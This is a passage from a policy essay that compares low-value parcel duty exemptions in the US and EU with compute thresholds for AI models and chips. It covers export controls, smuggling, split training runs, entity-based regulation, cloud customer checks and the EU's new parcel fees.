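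In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or "diffusion rule", set national quotas for AI chips and would have required licenses to export them to almost every country, but it included an allowance for small buyers. Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a recipient outside China and other arms-embargoed countries could receive chips with a combined processing performance of up to 26.9 million each year without a license.

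Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That makes 15,800 per chip, so the allowance came to

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips a year

A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described such quantities as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. That was fair, although 1,700 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 172 days. They would need nearly five years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

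One buyer could have posed as many. Ten companies, each with a full allowance, could have received 17,000 chips in a year, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, each allowance covered about $51 million of hardware, so the cost of registering another company would have been negligible by comparison.

To prevent splitting, BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Shipments from every exporter counted toward one total, and distributors could not use the allowance. Recipients had to certify in writing that they had not used it up, and exporters had to notify BIS before sending a shipment with a total processing performance of 3.2 million, or about 200 chips. On paper this was a much better aggregation rule than the American ban on separate lots, because the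 shipments had a shared identifier, one agency received the certificates, and nobody had to prove why a buyer had divided its orders.

But it depended on knowing who really owned each company. If a front company had a nominee owner, BIS would have seen a separate parent with its own allowance and a valid-looking certificate.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody found out how well the allowance would work.

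### The limits in December 2026

The chips that Nvidia redesigned for China are now slower than some it may be allowed to sell there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January and ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses for certain chips bound for China. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200's processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the original limit, and the MI325X's is about 20,900. BIS seems to have set the performance limit to fit chips already on sale, and the second limit covers memory bandwidth, which made the H20 valuable.

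Chinese companies could also get restricted chips by buying or renting them abroad. A license requirement has covered the foreign offices of Chinese-headquartered companies since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 clarifying that this requirement had survived the end of the diffusion rule.

BIS took longer to address renting. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, and BIS agreed in 2023 that this was a concern. It acted in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centers that already supply such computing have 90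 days to get a license.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, that many chips would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. BIS adds up the chips across "linked data centers", which are networked sites that share resources and workloads as one. If a Chinese company rented 500 H100s at each of two sites in Malaysia, each site would supply 7.9 million, below the threshold, but if the sites were linked, the total would be 15.8 million and the license requirement would apply. Order 14110's cluster threshold applied to each data center separately, so it would not have counted the two sites together.

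If the two sites belong to different companies and have no link between them, the customer may still escape the threshold, particularly if it uses training methods that need little communication. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep their Chinese customers' computing separate, and suggests that the industry send BIS comments on the threshold and the adding-up rule.

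That 12 million is now the closest thing to an exemption for small quantities. The November rule removed several of the diffusion rule's license exceptions and, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the one for chip manufacturing, so the yearly allowance appears to be gone. The rule also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be sent on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

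### Smuggling

Many restricted chips reached China anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis now puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. Both figures are rough because there are no public records of smuggled sales.

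In the best-documented cases, the smugglers lied about what the goods were or where they were going. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 to a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Prosecutors said that others in the same network had bought chips through straw purchasers and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Also in 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would receive servers worth about $390 million. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want to know whether officials mishandled a separate Singapore investigation into a company called Megaspeed.

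Small shipments do not seem to have been the main way around the chip limits. People have carried a few chips at a time in their luggage, but restricted chips need a license in any quantity, so splitting a shipment makes it easier to hide without making it legal. False declaration was therefore the bigger problem, at least in the cases that reached a court. Prosecutors prefer large cases, so court records may understate how much moved in small amounts.

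### How far the chip case applies to models

Nvidia had an unusually strong reason to redesign its products, because it could not sell a chip above the limit to China without a license. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁶ operations may still sell it in California but must publish some documents and report serious incidents. Those duties cost far less than losing a market, so I doubt a developer would accept a noticeably worse model to avoid them.

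A chip was also easy to redesign, because Nvidia could lower one figure in a finished design and sell the result many thousands of times. A developer who wants to use less computation has to make that decision for each model, before or during training, and usually ends up with a less capable model. Redesign is also easier to prove for chips. Anyone could compare the A800 with the A100 and see that only the interconnect differed, whereas a model whose training stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations has no larger version to compare it with.

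The lesson for lawmakers is to be careful about joining conditions with "and", because a company can avoid the rule by failing to meet any one of them. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending. These conditions are harder to exploit than a limit on interconnect speed, since few companies would give up revenue to escape a safety plan.

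BIS took a year to deal with the A800, about 18 months for the H20 and four years for rented chips. It is quicker than most regulators because it can put a rule into force first and take comments afterward. It defended this practice in 2022, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold in SB 53, so a gap there could easily stay open longer.

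## Does the parcel argument carry over to compute? The premises tested

The history of the import exemptions suggests an argument against compute thresholds. It has five premises:

1. The law measures a unit smaller than the activity that matters.
2. Staying below the threshold is worth more than it costs.
3. People can divide the activity without losing its value.
4. Authorities cannot link the parts.
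5. Exempt units come to matter, either all together or because of a single one.

If all five are true, the exemption erodes, and the law covers less and less of what lawmakers wanted it to cover.

All five premises were true of at least some parcels. The European limit applied to each consignment and the American limit to each person's daily imports, but both governments were losing revenue on the trade as a whole. Sending two $800 cameras separately saved hundreds of dollars, and the cameras worked just as well. Customs officers rarely knew that such parcels belonged together. By 2024, more than a billion exempt parcels a year were entering the United States.

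The duty-free exemptions could have failed without any evasion. Someone who bought a $47 dress had no need to split the order or hide anything, and most of the growth seems to have come from purchases like that. Even if nobody had split an order and customs officers could have traced every parcel to its buyer, the number of parcels would still have overwhelmed them. A compute threshold could also erode without evasion, so showing that evasion is hard isn't enough to show that the threshold will hold.

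### A model is often part of a system

Most compute thresholds count the compute used to train one model. Sara Hooker, who then headed a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that risk rarely comes from one model alone. Companies often pass a request through several models in turn, or let models use outside tools and call one another. The resulting system may be capable even if each model in it is weak.

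Suppose a company builds a system from 20 models, each trained separately with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold, but none of them reaches the EU's lower one.

Adding up the compute used to train each model in a system would be a poor fix. Twenty models with similar skills are not as capable together as one model trained with 20 times the compute, so the total would often exaggerate what the system can do. The total can also miss dangerous combinations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a developer with a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together, but the weaker model would add very little to the total.

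Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, doubts that any unit would work. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that what people call AI is a mixture of devices, networks, data and software, inseparable from computing in general. Governing AI would therefore mean governing chip production, cloud companies, data and software all at once, which he thinks would do serious harm to free expression and competition. He adds that most of the problems people blame on AI appeared earlier in the history of the internet.

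Mueller's argument is a strong one against trying to govern everything called AI, but a compute threshold depends only on how many operations a developer used to train a model. Since Mueller wrote, California has put SB 53 into force using developers' own figures, without controlling chips or networks.

Mueller's warning applies better to efforts to stop cheating. American export rules already require exporters to consider who rents computers in foreign data centers, and the leading proposal for detecting split training runs would have cloud companies share customer records.

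Mueller's later paper *The Myth of AGI* also disputes the danger itself, tracing the worst fears about artificial general intelligence to three fallacies. If that is right, there is little danger for a compute threshold to catch, and its erosion would do little harm.

### What a developer gains by staying below

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to get around because a developer who uses less compute normally ends up with a weaker model. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, halving training compute raises a model's prediction error by

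2^0.15 − 1 ≈ 11 percent

In Epoch AI's central scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.6-fold a year, so a developer that halves its compute falls back to the scale of the largest run from five to six months earlier. By contrast, the seller of the two cameras paid only for extra postage.

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million. Suppose that complying with a reporting law costs $2 million. A developer that wants to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be foolish to give up half of them to save $2 million. But one that planned 1.01 × 10²⁶ might well stop slightly early, since dropping the last 1 percent raises the model's error by only about 0.15 percent.

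Some models will therefore probably end up just under the threshold, as parcels did just under $800. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions observers who worry about such a "regulatory cliff" in SB 53. The models that escape this way would barely differ from those just above the threshold, so the direct loss is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that regulators who suspect gaming may audit how every developer counts its compute, which would take up everyone's time without making any model safer.

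The incentive to evade a threshold depends mostly on what crossing it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if developers only have to register, a badly placed threshold means some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. Heim and Koessler likewise want crude measures to trigger light duties. Their concern is fairness to developers of harmless models, but light duties also give developers little reason to evade.

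Companies have more reason to stay below a threshold when crossing it has heavier consequences. Nvidia redesigned its chips because it would otherwise have lost the Chinese market. The bipartisan bill that would let the federal government shut down models costing $100 million or more to train would give developers a much stronger reason to keep training costs just under that amount.

The easiest way to avoid a compute threshold may be to change how the law classifies the model. Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the total. The model could still learn a good deal of biology. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, could work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data.

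### Half an order and half a training run

Two cameras shipped in separate boxes both still work. But when two data centers train one model, neither half of the work is much use until the developer combines the halves, and the combined model has used as much compute as if one site had done all the training.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in an autumn 2024 essay that training models across several sites could make compute thresholds ineffective. Almost everyone in the field had a reason to make it work. Large companies wanted to pool their scattered data centers, and start-ups wanted cheap spare capacity. Universities with a few hundred chips each could combine them, and Chinese developers could get more out of the chips that export controls left them. Ball reasoned that a technical advance usually comes when so many people want it. A law that checked customers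 only above a certain amount of compute per data center would then give people "precise instructions" for evading it.

Ball was right that the technology would advance, but the parcel argument works only against thresholds for a single data center or customer, not against thresholds for a model's total compute.

Kryś and colleagues were more cautious in July 2025, calling evasion through split training a real but uncertain risk. For example, a developer could hide the pattern of a split run by waiting longer between exchanges. They still expected the largest cloud companies to stay ahead of volunteer networks, because those companies can copy any method the volunteers invent and can afford the fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of the best chips.

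So far they have been right. By their count, the leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million and aimed to train models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Covenant-72B, the largest run of its kind as of March 2026, performed about as well as a model Meta released in 2023.

Some ways of dividing the work do keep its value. A base model is useful on its own, so two companies that train a model in stages are more like the seller with two cameras, although the first company must give its model to the second.

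Moving computation from training to use is a bigger problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough computation during use could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The paper adds that most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model at GPT-4's level, because it takes a lot of research to get past the point where extra computation stops helping. Shifting computation to use is therefore less reliable than splitting an order, but a developer can do it without breaking any rule.

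### Billions of parcels and a few dozen models

Reviewing every AI model above a compute threshold would take far less work than checking every duty-free parcel. If customs officers had spent one minute on each of the 1.36 billion parcels that entered the United States under the exemption in 2024, they would have needed about 22.7 million hours, a year's work for more than 11,000 people. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator with 165 staff could spend a person-year on each. Kumar and Manning warn that even this number could strain governments, and Hooker notes that governments are short of people with AI expertise.

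Large training runs are also harder to hide than parcels. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues that nobody can inconspicuously acquire or use the tens of thousands of advanced chips these runs need.

Customs officers could see each parcel but often didn't know who was buying it, whereas AI regulators know who the large developers are but can't see how much compute went into each model. The public learned from a co-founder of Anthropic that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A few developers misreporting their compute totals, or counting them in their own favor, would be harder to notice than a secret data center.

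Even an honest developer may not know which compute to count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. They also describe a developer that uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Should the law cover the new model? What if human researchers did half the work, or the new model finds another design?

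An order number would have been enough to link the two camera parcels, but no identifier can determine how much one AI model derives from another, so lawmakers would have to choose a rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to choose different rules. A model could then be covered in New York and exempt in California even if both states used the same compute threshold.

### When one exempt model is enough

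Because one dangerous model could matter more than every other exempt model combined, much depends on how well training compute tracks danger.

Hooker mainly argues that compute is a poor indicator of danger and that the relationship between the two keeps changing. Doctors can use a fixed threshold for low birth weight because the distribution of birth weights barely changes from decade to decade, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability changes every year as developers improve their data and methods. Hooker adds that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Order 14110's biology threshold already looked wrong, since the protein model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold without appearing more dangerous than earlier models.

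No model in use had reached 10²⁶ operations when Hooker wrote in July 2024. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Hooker has since returned to the subject in *On the slow death of scaling*. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarizes that paper as arguing that bigger is not always better.

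Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy". It correlates with prediction error, error correlates with ability, and ability correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Suppose, for illustration, that each is 0.8 and that each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

They reply to Hooker that a first filter can be crude because it only selects models for closer testing. The EU similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks.

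This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, because testing can show that they are safe and the developer can then drop any unneeded precautions. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. The European Commission can designate such a model, but first needs a reason to examine it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives the best reason to expect few such misses. The most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a new danger would probably appear first in a model above the threshold. At the rates of progress that Barnett cites, regulators would then have perhaps 7 to 25 months of warning before models trained with a tenth of the compute caught up.

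That defense is weaker now. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train models to reason had grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Reasoning training also produced more ability per operation, so a model's total compute became a worse guide to its ability. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. California and the EU were right to count the later stages too, but even with them included, total compute is a less reliable guide to ability than it used to be.

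Some of the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP also advanced the frontier. A new danger could therefore appear in a model below California's threshold before it appears in any model the law covers. The EU's lower threshold would probably still cover that model.

Lowering California's threshold would help only for a while, because small models keep catching up with older large ones. According to Ball's 2024 essay, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key tests 18 months after its release.

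Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile, covering the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but the number of covered models would still grow with the industry, by about 18 percent a year in Epoch AI's central scenario.

### Models, clusters, chips and companies

The premises fare differently depending on what the law measures.

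| Threshold on | Is the unit too small? | Does staying below pay? | Can people divide the activity? | Are the parts hard to link? | Do exempt units matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Partly, because systems combine models | Rarely, if only reporting duties follow | Mostly not, except by stages or by shifting work to use | Partly, because developers report their own totals | Yes, increasingly as methods improve |
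| Clusters | Yes, one run can use several | Yes, for a developer avoiding notice | Yes, often with little loss of speed | Yes, unless owners and cloud companies share records | Yes, when they work together |
| Chips | Yes, a large run needs thousands | Yes, when a sale above the limit needs a license | Yes, buyers can combine weaker chips | Yes, once the chips are abroad | Yes, in large numbers |
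| Companies | Mostly not | Rarely, because it means spending or earning less | With difficulty, if the law counts affiliates | Mostly not, because companies keep accounts | Sometimes, because a cheap model can be dangerous |

Thresholds on chips and clusters most resemble the import exemptions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls on chips provide no way to detect a buyer combining weaker chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes more generally that "any single point of control will be circumvented", but still recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers of control.

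Applying the threshold to companies instead of models avoids most of the parcel problem, and Ball now prefers this approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. A company could not escape the law by training ten smaller models instead of one large one. They expect companies at the frontier to change more slowly than their models, and they count only five to ten such companies in the United States.

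Such a law could also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as a rival stealing a powerful algorithm or an employee sabotaging a security system. American law already regulates many financial institutions this way, partly because their products change quickly.

The main weakness is that $1 billion buys a great deal of computation. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, it would pay for

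$1 billion ÷ $70 million × 10²⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations

A real company also has to pay for staff and experiments. But if it spent $900 million on those and $100 million on a single training run, the run could use 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than California's threshold, without the company reaching the spending threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the size of the exempt run would grow even if Congress never changed the spending threshold.

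Lawmakers can also weaken a company threshold before it takes effect. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the revenue threshold in SB 53 rose from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was before the legislature, one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid in which a model's characteristics bring a company under the law, which then covers the company's risky activities in general. If the trigger were 10²⁶ operations, the $100 million run would bring the company under the law, and its duties could extend to its smaller models.

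## Remedies tried in customs and their counterparts for compute

American customs tried to fix its duty exemption for small parcels before suspending it, and the EU is still deciding what to charge in place of its exemption. Lawmakers could adapt most of these remedies to AI. Some would use records companies already keep, while others would require regulators to know about every model anyone trains.

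### Excluding risky goods and risky models

U.S. customs dropped its January 2025 plan to exclude goods subject to certain special tariffs from the duty-free exemption, partly because sellers could have misdescribed the goods. To separate excluded goods from exempt ones, officers would also have needed the product code and origin of every parcel, which is most of the paperwork the exemption was meant to save.

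President Trump's first suspension also excluded goods by category, covering only those from China and Hong Kong. He extended it to all countries after 119 days. Until then, a seller could have avoided the duty on a Chinese jacket by declaring it Vietnamese, and an officer who opened the parcel might not have been able to tell.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a lower compute threshold for a risky kind of model, such as Order 14110's 10²³ operations for biology. Developers could avoid that threshold by keeping biology below half of the total, but not if regulators counted only the operations spent on biological data. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ operations and a tenth of its tokens were DNA or protein sequences, about 10²⁴ operations would have gone into biology. That is ten times the biology threshold, but the order would have applied its higher threshold of 10²⁶ and exempted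 the model.

The drawback is that 10²³ operations cost only about $140,000 at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, so the rule would cover many university labs. The regulator would also have to trust or inspect each developer's account of its data. Inspecting these accounts is more realistic than inspecting parcels, because there are far fewer large biology models.

The remedy doesn't extend well to other dangers. A model learns to find software flaws largely from ordinary computer code, which nearly every language model trains on. A lower threshold for models trained on code would therefore apply to almost all of them.

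### Asking for more information

The American agency's simplified electronic entry required a product code for each parcel, but it did not stop false declarations, because a false code is as easy to enter as a true one.

The EU made its own attempt only after ending the exemption. According to Post & Parcel's *ParcelHero* (2026), sellers have had to give a product identifier for goods they send to European consumers since November 1, 2026. If inspectors find that one model of phone charger catches fire, the identifier should help them stop other parcels containing it. Over 60 percent of the products that inspectors checked in a 2025 campaign failed EU standards, according to the European Commission's *Guidance and legal text on temporary flat fee on low-value imports* (2026). Inspectors chose which kinds of product to check, so the failure rate for all imports may be lower.

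The equivalent for AI would be a short registration for models below the main threshold. The EU already requires documentation from 10²³ FLOP, but a registration could be much simpler. The developer might state only the number of operations used, the chips and hours, and any earlier model it started from. At 10²⁴ FLOP the computing alone costs about $1.4 million, so an hour of paperwork would add very little to the cost.

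The registration would be most useful for models trained in stages by different companies, where the stricter European obligations may apply to neither company even if training the finished model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission could add up the amounts in both entries and would have a reason to examine the model.

A register would need a minimum of its own, or it would fill with the tens of thousands of minor modifications on public websites. Developers could try to stay below that minimum too, but they would save only the hour of paperwork. Secret models are a harder problem, because anyone can check whether a published model is on the register, but nobody outside the company would notice a missing entry for a model used only internally.

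### Measuring the seller or the developer

Switzerland and Australia tax small parcels through large sellers instead of assessing each parcel. Switzerland does not collect import VAT on a parcel if the tax would be 5 francs or less, but since 2019 a foreign seller whose sales in such parcels reach 100,000 francs a year has had to register and charge Swiss VAT. Australia introduced a similar rule in 2018 for goods worth up to A$1,000, which applies to businesses with at least A$75,000 a year in Australian sales.

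Suppose a seller sends 10,000 Swiss customers a 40-franc scarf each. At the Swiss rate of 8.1 percent, the tax on one scarf is 3.24 francs, so customs would let every parcel through untaxed. Under the rule for sellers, however, the seller owes 32,400 francs in VAT on sales of 400,000 francs. Splitting orders into smaller parcels would not reduce that amount. To avoid the tax, the seller would have to split itself into at least five companies, as some Japanese firms did to qualify for a simplified tax.

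This rule works well for VAT because the tax office can apply one rate to a sales total. Customs duty depends on what each product is and where it was made, so a sales total isn't enough. A foreign seller might also not register. But the rule limits how much tax goes uncollected from an honest small seller. For one with sales of 99,000 francs, that is about 8,000 francs.

Entity-based AI regulation applies the same idea to developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose it with a threshold of $1 billion in yearly spending. Such regulation would also give inspectors access to models that a developer never releases, including a teacher model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one for sale.

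The main objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model, so the harm an exempt developer might do has no limit like the 8,000 francs. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third or less each year. An ability that first takes $1 billion of computing would then take at most $333 million a year later and $37 million after three years, even if chips got no cheaper. By then, a company far below the spending threshold could afford it.

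Lawmakers can reduce this problem by joining a company test and a model test with "or". California's SB 53 joins them with "and" for its heavier duties. Consider three hypothetical companies under a rule that covers anyone who spends $1 billion a year or trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations:

| Annual AI spending | Largest model (operations) | Covered by the spending test | Covered by the model test |
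|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| $500 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |
| $20 million | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The rule covers the first two companies, whereas a rule with "and" would cover neither. However, the $500 million company has the same duties as one ten times its size, which is close to what David Sacks fears for start-ups. Lawmakers could give it lighter duties. To cover the $20 million company, they would need either a rule for every developer or a power to designate individual models.

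### Making platforms and cloud companies responsible

Since July 2021, foreign sellers have been able to use the EU's Import One-Stop Shop (IOSS). The seller or the platform it uses registers in one EU country, charges VAT at checkout and pays it monthly, so customs has no VAT to collect at the border. According to VATupdate, a tax news site, 93 percent of e-commerce imports use the scheme.

The EU is now extending this approach from VAT to customs. In September 2026 the European Parliament approved a reform under which platforms and sellers that arrange sales from outside the EU to consumers in it will count as the importers. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight* (2026) reports that they will have to supply customs data, pay or guarantee the charges and ensure the goods comply with EU law. They must also be established in the EU or have a representative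 there with trusted-trader status. In November, EU governments agreed on further measures for collecting VAT, which the Council of the EU's *Taxation* (2026) describes as the last part of the overhaul.

A platform has information that customs officers lacked, including the order number, the buyer and the price paid. If it sends two $800 cameras through different carriers on different days, its records still show a single $1,600 order. Customs can also fine a company with European offices or hold its representative to account, which is much easier than pursuing thousands of small sellers abroad. Having to find a trusted representative may be expensive for an honest seller with only a few European customers.

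In AI, companies that rent out chips are best placed to play this role. In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that were training large models. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked Order 14110, on which the proposal partly relied. The November 2026 export rule on remote access is narrower, because it mainly concerns computing for Chinese companies.

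A full system of customer checks, like the one Seferis and Fist propose for finding split training runs, would cost large customers little. A customer that reaches 10²⁴ operations has rented H100s for about 700,000 hours and paid $1.4 million. An identity check costing $5,000 would add less than half a percent to that bill. The checks would be much less reasonable for someone renting one chip for an afternoon.

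Confidentiality is a bigger concern than the expense. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI start-ups and develop their own models. A start-up would not want a competitor to examine its training plans or share them with other cloud companies. Sending the reports only to a regulator would help, but the cloud company would still have to collect the information.

Customer checks also miss developers that own their chips, such as Google and xAI. Regulators can at least identify companies of that size and make them report directly. A smaller developer that buys its own chips would be harder to find.

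### Charging a little on everything

On November 1, 2026, the EU added a handling fee of €2 per item to its €3 duty on small parcels. The fee applies to parcels of any value. Its legal basis is Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2152, published in the EU's official journal on October 21, according to DutyAhead's guide for sellers, *The EU €2 handling fee from 1 November 2026*. *EU to introduce handling fee on small parcels coming into the bloc* (Van Dessel, 2026) reports that the fee, unlike the flat duty, has no end date.

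The Cyprus News Agency reported that the amount is supposed to reflect the minimum cost of processing the goods. This reverses the logic of the old exemption, because the importer now pays the cost of collection and the government need not lose money even on a parcel that owes almost no duty.

Daily Baltic's *EU to charge handling fee on parcels from outside the bloc* (2026) gives the example of a small parcel with three lines on its customs form, which is charged €9 in duty and €6 in handling fees. The charges on a parcel with one line total €5. They add proportionally more to the price of cheaper goods, since €5 is more than half the price of a €9 phone case but less than 4 percent of the price of a €140 coat.

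The EU says that businesses, not consumers, must pay the handling fee, but sellers can raise their prices to cover it. *EU’s new levy on parcels kicks in* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes the European Consumer Organisation's concern that some platforms may add the cost only at the last step of a purchase, which EU law forbids.

Flat charges changed what a seller gains by cheating. The duty on a parcel worth up to €150 no longer depends on its value, so declaring a €100 coat at €40 reduces the VAT but not the duty. The seller can instead save €5 by declaring a hat and a shirt as one kind of product.

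Splitting can still save money on orders above €150, because these are charged the ordinary tariff. Suppose a customer orders ten identical shirts for €200, with an ordinary duty of 12 percent. Sent as one parcel, the order is charged €24 in duty and €2 in handling fees, or €26 in total. Sent as two parcels of five shirts, it is charged €5 per parcel, or €10 in total. Splitting saves €16, minus the cost of the second delivery. A €100 order of the same shirts is charged €5 as one parcel and €10 as two, so splitting it costs the seller money. The gain above €150 should disappear when the ordinary tariff applies to every parcel, which the EU plans for July 2028.

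### Parcels after the flat duty

The number of small parcels fell quickly once the €3 duty began. Dutch customs had been receiving about a million a day. In *Cheap Chinese parcels to the Netherlands fall 46% after EU levy*, Gore-Langton (2026) reported that the number fell by 46 percent in July and August compared with the previous six months. In *The EU halves the cheap parcel influx*, Vasques (2026) used Dutch and Belgian customs data to put the fall at nearly 50 percent by mid-September.

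Other estimates vary widely. In late August, Liabot (2026), in *Chinese imports plunge 30% to 40% after EU tax on small parcels*, gave a smaller figure. Two later reports on the first three months gave larger ones. Euronews' *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* (2026) put the fall at 60 percent, and Curierul Național's *CESE* (2026) put it at 70 percent, a figure it attributes to the European Economic and Social Committee. The fall may have deepened over the summer, or the reports may use different starting points. The Dutch figure is the most useful because it comes from customs and has a stated basis for comparison.

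The Dutch postal company PostNL reported a smaller drop, with parcels from abroad falling by 32 percent in the third quarter, mainly because fewer came from Asia (Darroch, 2026, *International parcels drop by 32% after EU imposes surcharge*). These parcels had already fallen by 15 percent in the second quarter, before the duty began, so the duty may not explain all of the later decline. FashionUnited's *The volume shift* reports that some platforms had also moved stock into Europe ahead of the deadline.

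The duty still raised a good deal of money. In a report on the Dutch figures, Gore-Langton gives €134 million for July, or about 45 million items at €3 each. The Irish Times' *EU’s small parcel fee targeting Chinese goods leads to drop in imports* (2026) reports €224 million in seven weeks at Belgium's main entry point, or about 75 million items.

### How much moved to warehouses

Sellers had a strong reason to switch to bulk shipments. Suppose a platform imports 10,000 shirts worth €4 each to a European warehouse, and the ordinary duty is 12 percent. It owes €4,800. If it sends the same shirts one by one from China, the duty and handling fee come to €50,000. Importing in bulk saves the platform €45,200, which it can put toward storage.

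Gore-Langton reports that Dutch customs officials said platforms were importing more goods in bulk and shipping them from warehouses inside the EU, with similar changes in France and Belgium.

 

The head of the Dutch customs service welcomed the change, because officers can screen one large shipment for unsafe goods more easily than many separate parcels.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much trade moved in this way. Chatterjee (2026) reports that e-commerce shipments from China to Europe fell sharply after July 1, which led to cuts in cargo capacity and changes in how sellers fill orders. But we can't tell from this fall alone how much of the missing trade moved to bulk cargo and how much was never bought.

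Sales data suggest that shoppers also bought less. Joko, a shopping app that tracks the bank transactions of 1.5 million people in France, found that sales between June and July fell 50 percent at Temu, 37 percent at AliExpress and 15 percent at Shein, according to Premium Beauty News. Bank records should include purchases shipped from European warehouses, so a move to warehouses cannot easily explain the fall. But some customers may have ordered in June to avoid the duty, which would exaggerate the fall. In Estonia, several electronics sellers reported sales increases of 10 to 20 percent, according to Daily Baltic.

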